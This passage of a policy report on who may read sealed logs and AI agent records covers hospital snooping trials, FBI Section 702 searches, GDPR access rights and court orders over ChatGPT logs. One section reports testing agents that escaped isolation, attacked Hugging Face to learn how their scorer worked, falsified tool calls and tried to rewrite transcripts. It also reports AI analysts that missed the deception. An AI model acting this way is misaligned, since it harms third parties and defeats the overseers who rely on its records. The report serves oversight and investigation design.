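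Looser rules also explain accesses that they shouldn't. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, made by pairing employees and patients at random. With the groups they preferred, more than 90% of the first accesses that the software explained were real. This test is too easy, because people don't snoop at random. A nurse who looks up a colleague's illness may well work with the colleague's doctor, and the software would then explain the access as innocent.

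Even with 94% of accesses explained, about 270,000 a week would remain. Fabbri later founded a company to sell the method, and Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) advertises that the method filters out 95–99% of accesses.

The manufacturer has far fewer accesses to review. If software explained 94% of its 10,000, 600 would remain. If all 200 improper accesses were among those 600, a random check of 150 of them would find about 50 improper ones, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size from the whole log. If the software had wrongly explained 150 of the 200, the check would still find about 12, but a reviewer who checked only unexplained accesses would never find the other 150. The reviewer might therefore check 100 unexplained accesses and 50 explained ones, in addition to every break-glass opening.

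### A trial of email warnings

The best evidence that review changes behavior comes from a trial at a large American academic medical center. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without permission between January and July 2018. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email the night they were caught, and sent nothing to the other 225. The email said that the system had identified them, that their access had no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorized access violates privacy.

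Four of the employees who received the email (2%) did it again by the end of July, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40%). That is a reduction of about 95%. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Culbertson is the chief executive of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Protenus was also the lead sponsor, according to MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration.
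- The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized", although it describes random selection and the registration calls the trial randomized. The methods section also mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another paper.
- The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial had ended, so the employees in the control group may have concluded that nobody minded. A hospital that already punishes snooping might gain less from the emails.
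- The trial counted only the accesses that the software detected. An employee who switched to a colleague's login would have looked like a success.

The email may also have worked by informing staff rather than frightening them, since some may not have known that the hospital forbids them to open the records of relatives and friends without written authorization. Of the 326 repeat violations in the control group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. This pattern fits an employee checking on a sick parent every few days, but it also fits one following a former partner's treatment.

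This pattern shows a weakness in Fabbri and LeFevre's rules. Software that accepts an earlier access as a reason for the next would have marked those 313 violations, or 96% of the repeats, as explained. The manufacturer should accept a repeat access as explained only if the first one was.

Sending such emails would cost the manufacturer almost nothing, and it should send them quickly because 27% of the repeat violations came within ten days of the first. The emails should be used to request a reason before anyone is accused, since some unexplained accesses will be legitimate. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one hospital in Taiwan, found that the more closely employees felt watched, the less the certainty of punishment influenced their intention to follow the rules. This is a reason not to overdo the monitoring, although the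 survey measured intentions rather than behavior, which the American trial measured.

### FBI searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages with Americans. The FBI can search its share of the material for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and for years many of its searches broke the rules.

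The FBI began to tighten those rules in 2021. Under procedures it introduced in 2023, staff involved in an improper search immediately lose access to the raw data until a review is complete. A law passed in April 2024 added requirements for prior approval, made supervisors answerable for their staff's searches, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The table combines figures from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) and *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Each reporting year ends in November.

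| Reporting year | FBI searches about Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The figures count unique search terms, so ten searches for the same address count as one. If the FBI runs 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, all 50 count. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports an earlier fall from 3.4 million to about 204,000 in the year to November 2022, though those figures probably include repeated searches.

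ODNI attributes the low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to individual caution. Evidence also suggests that the remaining searches are more often proper. The fact sheet reports that officials now review every search about an American and find that 98.9% comply with the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2025 that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have ended, although Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) notes that this conclusion relied on oversight reports from the FBI and the Justice Department. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) also notes that compliance improved after the FBI let only attorneys approve these searches.

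Critics reply that the FBI wasn't counting all its searches. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers learned of a filtering tool that let FBI staff search Section 702 data for Americans. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the FBI did not count or audit these searches, record reasons for them or obtain the required approvals. The FBI disabled the tool in early 2025. Just Security, a law and policy publication, points out that the figures for 2024 and 2025 are therefore incomplete, and perhaps those for earlier years too. Nobody has published the number of uncounted searches, so the true fall could be much smaller than 94%. The American Prospect reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to filter tools, at the FBI and the National Security Agency.

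The fall also has explanations unrelated to misconduct. The 2024 law banned some previously legal searches, and cautious staff may have avoided lawful, useful ones, as some Norwegian hospital staff did when they thought about logging. The rise in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that staff followed the rules less closely, either. Searches to meet courts' rules on disclosing evidence rose from 113 to 1,081, which might account for up to half of the increase, though that count includes duplicates and the total doesn't.

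Without a control group like the one in the email trial, nobody can separate these causes. The new rules probably reduced improper searches, given the size of the fall and the inspector general's findings, but the figures can't show by how much.

As with the filtering tool, the manufacturer's staff could search payloads with a dashboard filter or a spreadsheet without anyone thinking of it as a search. If every program has to request payloads from one service, and that service writes the access log, a new tool can't bypass the log by accident.

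Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year approval that the surveillance court gave in March. In early December Congress was still considering whether to renew Section 702 and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### The affected person's right to see the log

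The manager who approved the cartons may want to know who has been reading their messages. In the leading European case on this, *Pankki S* (C-579/21), staff at a Finnish bank looked at the customer data of a colleague who also banked there, in late 2013. The colleague found out and in 2018, after being dismissed, asked the bank who had looked, when and why. The bank said it had been checking for a conflict of interest, because someone with the same surname owed money to a customer whom the colleague advised, but it refused to name the staff involved.

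The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in June 2023 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to the dates and purposes of consultations of their personal data. In this case, a bank's staff had looked at the data before the GDPR took effect, but the right still applied because the request came afterwards. People generally have no right to the names of employees who acted under the employer's authority and on its instructions, unless they need a name to exercise their rights effectively, and even then the employee's own rights count. An employee who snooped against instructions would have a weaker claim to having their name withheld.

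In the carton case, the manager could therefore learn that someone read the approval on 29 October to establish the quantity, but probably not the auditor's name. The reason for the access also seems more useful than the name. Fabbri and LeFevre observe that patients often don't recognize the names of people who opened their records and want to know why they did. In 2011, American regulators instead proposed giving patients the names of everyone who had opened their electronic records.

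The supplier can't rely on *Pankki S* to learn who read its quotation, because the GDPR protects people and not companies. The supplier would need a contract clause entitling it to similar information.

The ruling concerns people who ask, and most won't, because they don't know that anyone has looked at the records. The manufacturer therefore still needs to send notices unprompted. It can delay a notice that would risk tampering or warn an accomplice, or that a court forbids, but it should not delay one to avoid embarrassment. If someone makes a formal request under the GDPR, the manufacturer can't withhold the information because of its own policy. It needs a basis in the regulation itself or in a law that restricts the right of access, for instance to protect a criminal investigation.

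The panel should decide on any delay in sending the notice, since the person who wants the payloads has an interest in secrecy. It could allow 30 days at a time and require fresh reasons for each extension. Software should send the notice on the thirtieth day unless the panel has extended the delay, because relying on someone to remember is risky, as Smith's forgotten seals show.

A suspect might also ask to see the log during those 30 days. If the manufacturer normally answers in full, refusing would reveal the investigation, and saying that nobody had looked would be dishonest and probably unlawful. The manufacturer can avoid both by telling everyone who asks that its answer may leave out accesses that the law allows it to disclose later.

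## What happened when outsiders opened OpenAI's agent transcripts

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers read the transcripts of agents that had attacked another company. OpenAI, which operated the agents, largely set the terms of access. The case involved no split keys or authorizing panel, so it isn't a direct test of those designs, but it shows what outsiders learn when an operator controls access to its own records.

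OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. By 13 July, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

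### The terms of access

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

- They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.
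- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data came from the final week.
- They read the records on OpenAI's premises, over six days in total.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but could request data and question staff. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

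The agreement excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation had worked. The researchers took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000.

The researchers also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and told the researchers that its own staff couldn't use the model either.

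### How the evidence grew over three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the researchers back twice after their drafts pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Too little time and certainty for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
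| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete set, which also revealed falsified entries |

The researchers discovered how much was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with the messages on the board. During the second visit, they drew 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

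OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it used a simpler search, close to one that the researchers had proposed, for every agent in the hacking test that had used the board. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although six of those links were less certain than the rest. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, the chance of finding at least 99 would have been:

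0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 0.037, or about 4%

The set was therefore probably more complete than that, as the researchers also concluded. Any investigator who receives records from an operator could use this method if a second record exists to compare them with. It would miss agents that communicated only through other channels. The researchers found some use of other channels but believe these carried a small minority of the messages.

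If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the researchers would have published after seeing perhaps a third of the relevant activity, and without knowing that agents had falsified anything. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have chosen not to. On 3 August the researchers proposed either getting a broader set of data or publishing with a clear warning about what was missing. OpenAI initially chose the warning because assembling the data would take too long, but less than two weeks later it provided most of what they wanted.

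### AI analysts and their errors

Most of the 1.2 million board entries were fragments of files. The researchers identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files among them. The transcripts were much longer, often many millions of tokens each (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At an average of only 2 million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2 billion words, which would take a person 65 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. On the last visit, OpenAI let the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for AI models to read all those transcripts once in under seven minutes.

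The researchers therefore left most of the reading to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked selected passages themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe several errors:

- While preparing an early chart, one analyst missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception failed to find the falsified entries.
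- An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

The last error is the most worrying because the analyst seems to have adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

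Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a test of using AI to counter rogue AI, and concludes that the idea "came up short". That seems too harsh for this case, since the researchers could not have covered the material in the time they had without the analysts. But the researchers had to trust many summaries they couldn't check.

Future investigators could estimate how much deception an AI analyst misses by comparing its judgments with people's. Suppose people judge 20 of 100 excerpts deceptive, and the analyst, given the same 100, flags 14 of those 20 and nothing else. It has found 70% of them, so if it then flags 700 excerpts in the full set, the true number is probably nearer 1,000 (700/0.7). This assumes that the test excerpts are typical, and both counts would still omit deception that people fail to recognize.

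A second AI analyst from a different developer would also help, because it would be less likely to miss the same things as the first. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run another developer's openly available model on its own machines and let the investigators choose the model and write its instructions.

### Falsified entries

The researchers found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but a successful falsification might be undetectable. Several agents also tried to rewrite an earlier part of their transcripts, but the researchers saw none succeed.

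Sealing a record does not make a false entry reliable, whether the entry records a manager's approval or an agent's tool call. An investigator in a case like OpenAI's should therefore compare the transcripts with the victim's logs, which the operator's agents had less opportunity to alter.

Reasoning text can help too. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. The researchers found no sign that the agents disguised their reasoning, and some agents openly discussed the falsified results in it. This is a good argument for keeping reasoning text under seal instead of leaving it out, as the Agent Flight Recorder does. But reasoning text may become less useful. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible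 misbehavior.

Agents could probably have edited old messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, partly because they had little reason to. If OpenAI had sent a hash of each day's new entries to an outside service, the researchers could have checked whether old messages had been changed.

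### The dispute over the terms

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. They point to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, OpenAI's willingness to involve outsiders early, and staff who answered questions at a busy time. They also acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

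David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they can press a company against the risk of losing access. He wanted dozens of fully independent investigators with as much time and access as they needed. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane-crash investigation where the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Wildeford is right about the time, but the comparison with missing wreckage is less fair because the researchers eventually received nearly all the relevant transcripts for the main week, although they couldn't run the model.

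Several members of Congress also objected. In a letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report of 3 September that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only a single week. The researchers' account is broadly the same, except that it describes the seven questions as agreed rather than dictated. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The researchers' statement on redactions covers only their report, so it doesn't address his complaint. CyberScoop also quotes Hawley as saying that the outsiders had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

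Representative Greg Casar criticized OpenAI for offering "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access instead of releasing the logs (Casar, 2026). Releasing everything would probably have been a mistake, because the agents had posted stolen credentials, working attack tools and private Hugging Face records on the message board, and publishing these could have harmed the victim again. Casar's objection to the dates is stronger, because they excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and most of an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that lasted until 19 July.

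Soon after the report was published, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki for about two months earlier in the year to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that independent researchers found signs that OpenAI staff already knew. OpenAI called the episode similar to incidents it had already disclosed and said that the industry had no standard for reporting them. The agreement for the investigation had ruled out asking about similar incidents, which might have uncovered the wiki, though nothing shows that OpenAI chose the investigation's scope to hide it.

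### What an independent authorizer would change

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They contrast this with air crashes, where government investigators can compel evidence. A hypothetical alternative is a panel like the one proposed for the carton dispute, with controlled access to OpenAI's transcripts.

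The panel would probably have allowed more questions. Hugging Face could have submitted its own, and someone would surely have asked whether OpenAI's agents had done anything similar elsewhere. That question could have justified opening almost every transcript OpenAI held. To limit the intrusion, the panel could have had investigators first search the event records for unexpected communication between agents, then open only the matching transcripts. Explaining how the behavior arose in training would still have been difficult. The Decoder reports that METR expects an investigation covering such causes to take weeks or months.

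The period covered would change the most. A panel could follow events for 69 days instead of 18, from the first note an agent left for others, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates to 12 May, until the company detected the intrusion on 19 July. Some evidence from the earlier weeks may no longer exist, because OpenAI told the researchers that it had erased an earlier message board when it replaced the software store in early July. However, OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, so a panel could order a search for the messages there.

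Investigators might well continue to read the records on the premises, since this helps protect Hugging Face's data as well as OpenAI's secrets. But the panel could keep access open until they had finished writing. Wijk and colleagues wrote part of their report after leaving the building, and in several footnotes they admit that they could no longer check details such as which agent had written a passage or whether it had carried out a plan. If the panel controlled the reading room, it would also be harder for OpenAI to see which records interested the investigators.

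The ban on direct access to infrastructure should mostly stay. Unrestricted access would expose unrelated projects and create another set of powerful accounts for attackers to steal. Investigators mainly need to decide what to search for and watch OpenAI run the search, because changing the search made such a difference in August. Wijk and colleagues had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. A panel could demand a signed statement and penalize a false one, but it still couldn't recover transcripts that OpenAI's systems hadn't kept.

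A panel could also order OpenAI to reactivate the main model for supervised tests, to help show whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. The panel should be reluctant to do this because of what the model did the last time OpenAI tested it.

The panel's independence would matter most to readers in decisions about redaction. OpenAI would propose each cut and the panel would decide. The researchers' private draft quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased other passages, in some cases without being sure what the passages meant. A panel might have allowed more quotations or agreed that they would help competitors, but either way the decision would have been made by someone with no stake in OpenAI's reputation. The public statement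 on redactions is worth keeping no matter who the authorizer is.

The panel would choose and pay the investigators. This would partly answer Krueger's objection, because they couldn't lose access to the case by displeasing OpenAI. But they might still want its cooperation on other work, and few people have the necessary skills. Compulsory investigations could also make companies more reluctant to admit an incident, so triggering one shouldn't depend on the operator. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, and a report from the victim could have triggered an investigation.

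Independent authorization would not correct falsified entries, and reviewing a longer period of records would make investigators rely even more on AI analysts. Authorization might also take longer. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on terms eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the report appeared four weeks later. A panel that had to settle arguments about 69 days of records and a company's training secrets would find it hard to work that quickly. To reduce the delay, it could approve a narrow review of the main week at once, order OpenAI to preserve everything else, and decide the wider questions while the first investigators read.

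## Court orders, breaches and the choice to delete

An independent panel can decide who reads an agent record only while both sides accept its authority, and a court doesn't have to accept it. If the supplier sues in the United States over the cartons, it can ask for any relevant record in the manufacturer's "possession, custody, or control", and a judge decides whether the request is proportionate. The manufacturer can't refuse on the grounds that its own rules keep event 418 sealed. Encryption doesn't help either, because the judge can order the manufacturer to obtain the key. A private seal binds the operator's staff and contractors but not the judge, though it may persuade the judge that a careful procedure already exists.

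A court can order an operator to keep records it meant to delete, hand them to an opposing party, or let the public read them. American courts did all three with ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and 2026.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other news organizations followed. The plaintiffs also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and wanted its logs to find out how often. But OpenAI erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them.

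In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so voluntarily. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

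The newspapers argued that people who used ChatGPT to avoid paying for news would delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI (2025) objected that nobody had produced evidence of this, that compliance would take months of engineering, and that the newspapers could sample the tens of billions of chats it kept anyway. The objection is partly persuasive, but a sample of chats that people chose to keep can't show whether the deleted ones were different.

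OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. This resembles the manufacturer's seal, except that many of the people whose data was sealed had asked OpenAI not to keep it.

The lawsuit was about newspaper articles, but the order also covered unrelated businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. If the manufacturer's agent had used the interface without zero data retention, OpenAI would have kept copies of the agent's prompts, including suppliers' quotations.

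The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved two weeks later. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from listed accounts. In October OpenAI said it was still holding user data from April to September under the same restrictions.

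### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Meanwhile, the parties were arguing about the logs that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for 120 million chats in July 2025, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work.

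On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, because chats that contained no news articles could still bear on its fair use defense. The judge considered three safeguards sufficient for users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the plaintiffs could do with them. OpenAI (2025) objected again in December, after Wang had ordered it to give the same logs to a second group of plaintiffs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Stein added that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

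The first safeguard is weaker than it sounds for a regular user. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million would include one in 1,000. Someone with 500 chats would then have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of having at least one in the sample. Removing names helps, but a person who describes an unusual illness and a small employer may still be recognizable.

The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also excluded deleted chats. The separate store, which had caused much of the argument, therefore seems to have contributed nothing to the sample.

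In March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organizations asked for sanctions. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of chats, replaced millions of those they had requested, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was unusable. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't easily search its logs when it had already done so. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain substantial copying. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

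An operator could prevent part of this dispute by publishing a hash of its full list of events before anyone chooses a sample, so it couldn't replace an entry unnoticed. Both sides could then use a random number that neither controls to pick entries from the list. This wouldn't recover payloads deleted earlier, but it would let the other side count them.

### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

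OpenAI asked the federal court in Northern California to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. A court seal keeps a filed document from the public, though the parties have usually read it. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the logs as a whole. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had to show specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the history of public access to court records and the public policies favoring disclosure.

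Corley found that OpenAI had not done so, and that a blanket request was particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. In the month or more that the request was pending, no individual had claimed a privacy interest. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applied to ChatGPT.

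The judge did allow narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons. The parties have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing those passages under seal. But Corley rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who claimed to be a minor with mental health problems are central to the case. The remaining logs are due for release on 8 December.

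### From chat logs to agent records

Both cases concern people's chats with ChatGPT, not the records of agents carrying out tasks. But the rules on evidence and public access are general, so a judge could apply them to the carton dispute.

The New York Times case shows how a request can grow. If the supplier claims only that the manufacturer approved 5,000 cartons, three events should be enough. If it claims that the agent habitually adds a zero to quantities, every other order becomes relevant. The manufacturer could instead offer a random sample of 50 orders, which would almost certainly include the mistake if the agent had made it in 10% of its orders. Stein's ruling suggests that the judge might not accept the manufacturer's offer to search the orders itself and report the result. The supplier would have good reason to object, since what investigators found in OpenAI's agent transcripts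 depended so heavily on the search they used.

Removing identifying details would be harder than for most chats. A purchase order makes little sense without a supplier, an account and an address, so the manufacturer would have to replace each with a consistent label such as "supplier B". A rival might still recognize supplier B from its prices.

People who appear in an agent record may also have a stronger claim to privacy than ChatGPT's users. Stein distinguished an earlier case about secret wiretaps partly because those users had voluntarily given their data to OpenAI. A rival supplier who emailed a quotation to the purchasing department may not have known that an agent would read it or repeat it in its reasoning text.

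If the payloads became evidence in court, the Tumbler Ridge ruling suggests that the manufacturer would need a separate reason for each passage it wanted to hide. American courts often accept trade secrets as a reason, so the manufacturer would have a fair chance of keeping rivals' current prices secret, but not the quantity of cartons, which is the subject of the case. Tiers would make such a narrow request easier to prepare, since the manufacturer could file the tool arguments openly and ask to hide only parts of the messages and reasoning text.

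### Protective orders and Airbnb v. Tillman

A protective order is a court order that limits who may see the evidence one side gives the other, what they may do with it, and when they must return or destroy it. Some orders let only the opposing side's lawyers read the most sensitive material. The supplier's lawyers could then check a rival's quotation without showing it to their client.

Such an order works only if the recipients follow it, and their software can make that difficult. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, the protective order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete the material from the tool, keep unauthorized people out and use a secure environment.

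*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a dispute over Airbnb's confidential files. Alan Tillman, representing himself, kept the files on his own computer and gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, permission to read the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it out of his AI tools' reach and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. But the judge refused to ban AI from the whole case or strike the filings he had written with it.

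Tillman also said that he could delete his own folder but could not certify what happened in the provider's retention or backup systems. Few customers could certify this. If the supplier's lawyer asks an agent to summarize event 412, the agent produces a new agent record, which may be stored on another company's servers, outside the manufacturer's seal. The parties should agree in advance which AI tools each side may use, whether the provider keeps prompts, and who will confirm deletion. They can avoid most of the problem by having the auditor read the payloads on a supervised machine.

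### Key holders in several countries

The manufacturer might try to make a seal resistant to courts by choosing key holders abroad. If opening the seal takes three of five holders, with two in the United States and one each in Germany, Switzerland and Japan, an American judge could directly compel only two of the three needed.

But the judge also has power over the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's contract lets it request an unsealing, the judge will probably find that the manufacturer controls the payloads and order it to make the request. A foreign law against complying may not excuse it. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law restricting the export of evidence did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. Judges must weigh the foreign country's interests, but they may still order a company to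 produce the evidence.

European law can conflict with an American court order. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although other grounds for the transfer may apply. A German key holder might therefore ask the American court to send its request through the German authorities. This could take months, and the judge might penalize the manufacturer in the meantime. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge can treat disputed facts as proven against a party that disobeys an order to produce evidence.

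Foreign holders are thus more likely to delay an order than to defeat it. They also delay the supplier, who may be in the right. Each extra country adds another court that might order the holder there to cooperate or to refuse. There are still good reasons to spread the holders out, such as protection against a local disaster or a government that ignores its own laws. The manufacturer should write down in advance which courts' final orders the holders will follow, and require the holders to notify the people affected unless a court forbids it.

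### Breaches of restricted stores

Intruders can steal records that an operator has restricted without a court order. These records are attractive targets because someone has already picked out the sensitive ones.

In August 2025 the administrative office of the US federal courts confirmed that sophisticated and persistent attackers had targeted the courts' electronic filing system. Most filings in the system were public, but some were sealed. The press reported that the intruders might have reached documents identifying confidential informants, and that investigators suspected Russian involvement. Some courts responded by keeping sealed filings off the ordinary system. They had taken similar steps after an earlier breach came to light in January 2021, moving highly sensitive documents to paper or to computers without a network connection.

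The seal on such a filing mainly limits which users may view it, and the filing system must be able to open it for them. The manufacturer's payloads would be safer because their private keys are stored elsewhere, but an intruder could still read the manufacturer's event records.

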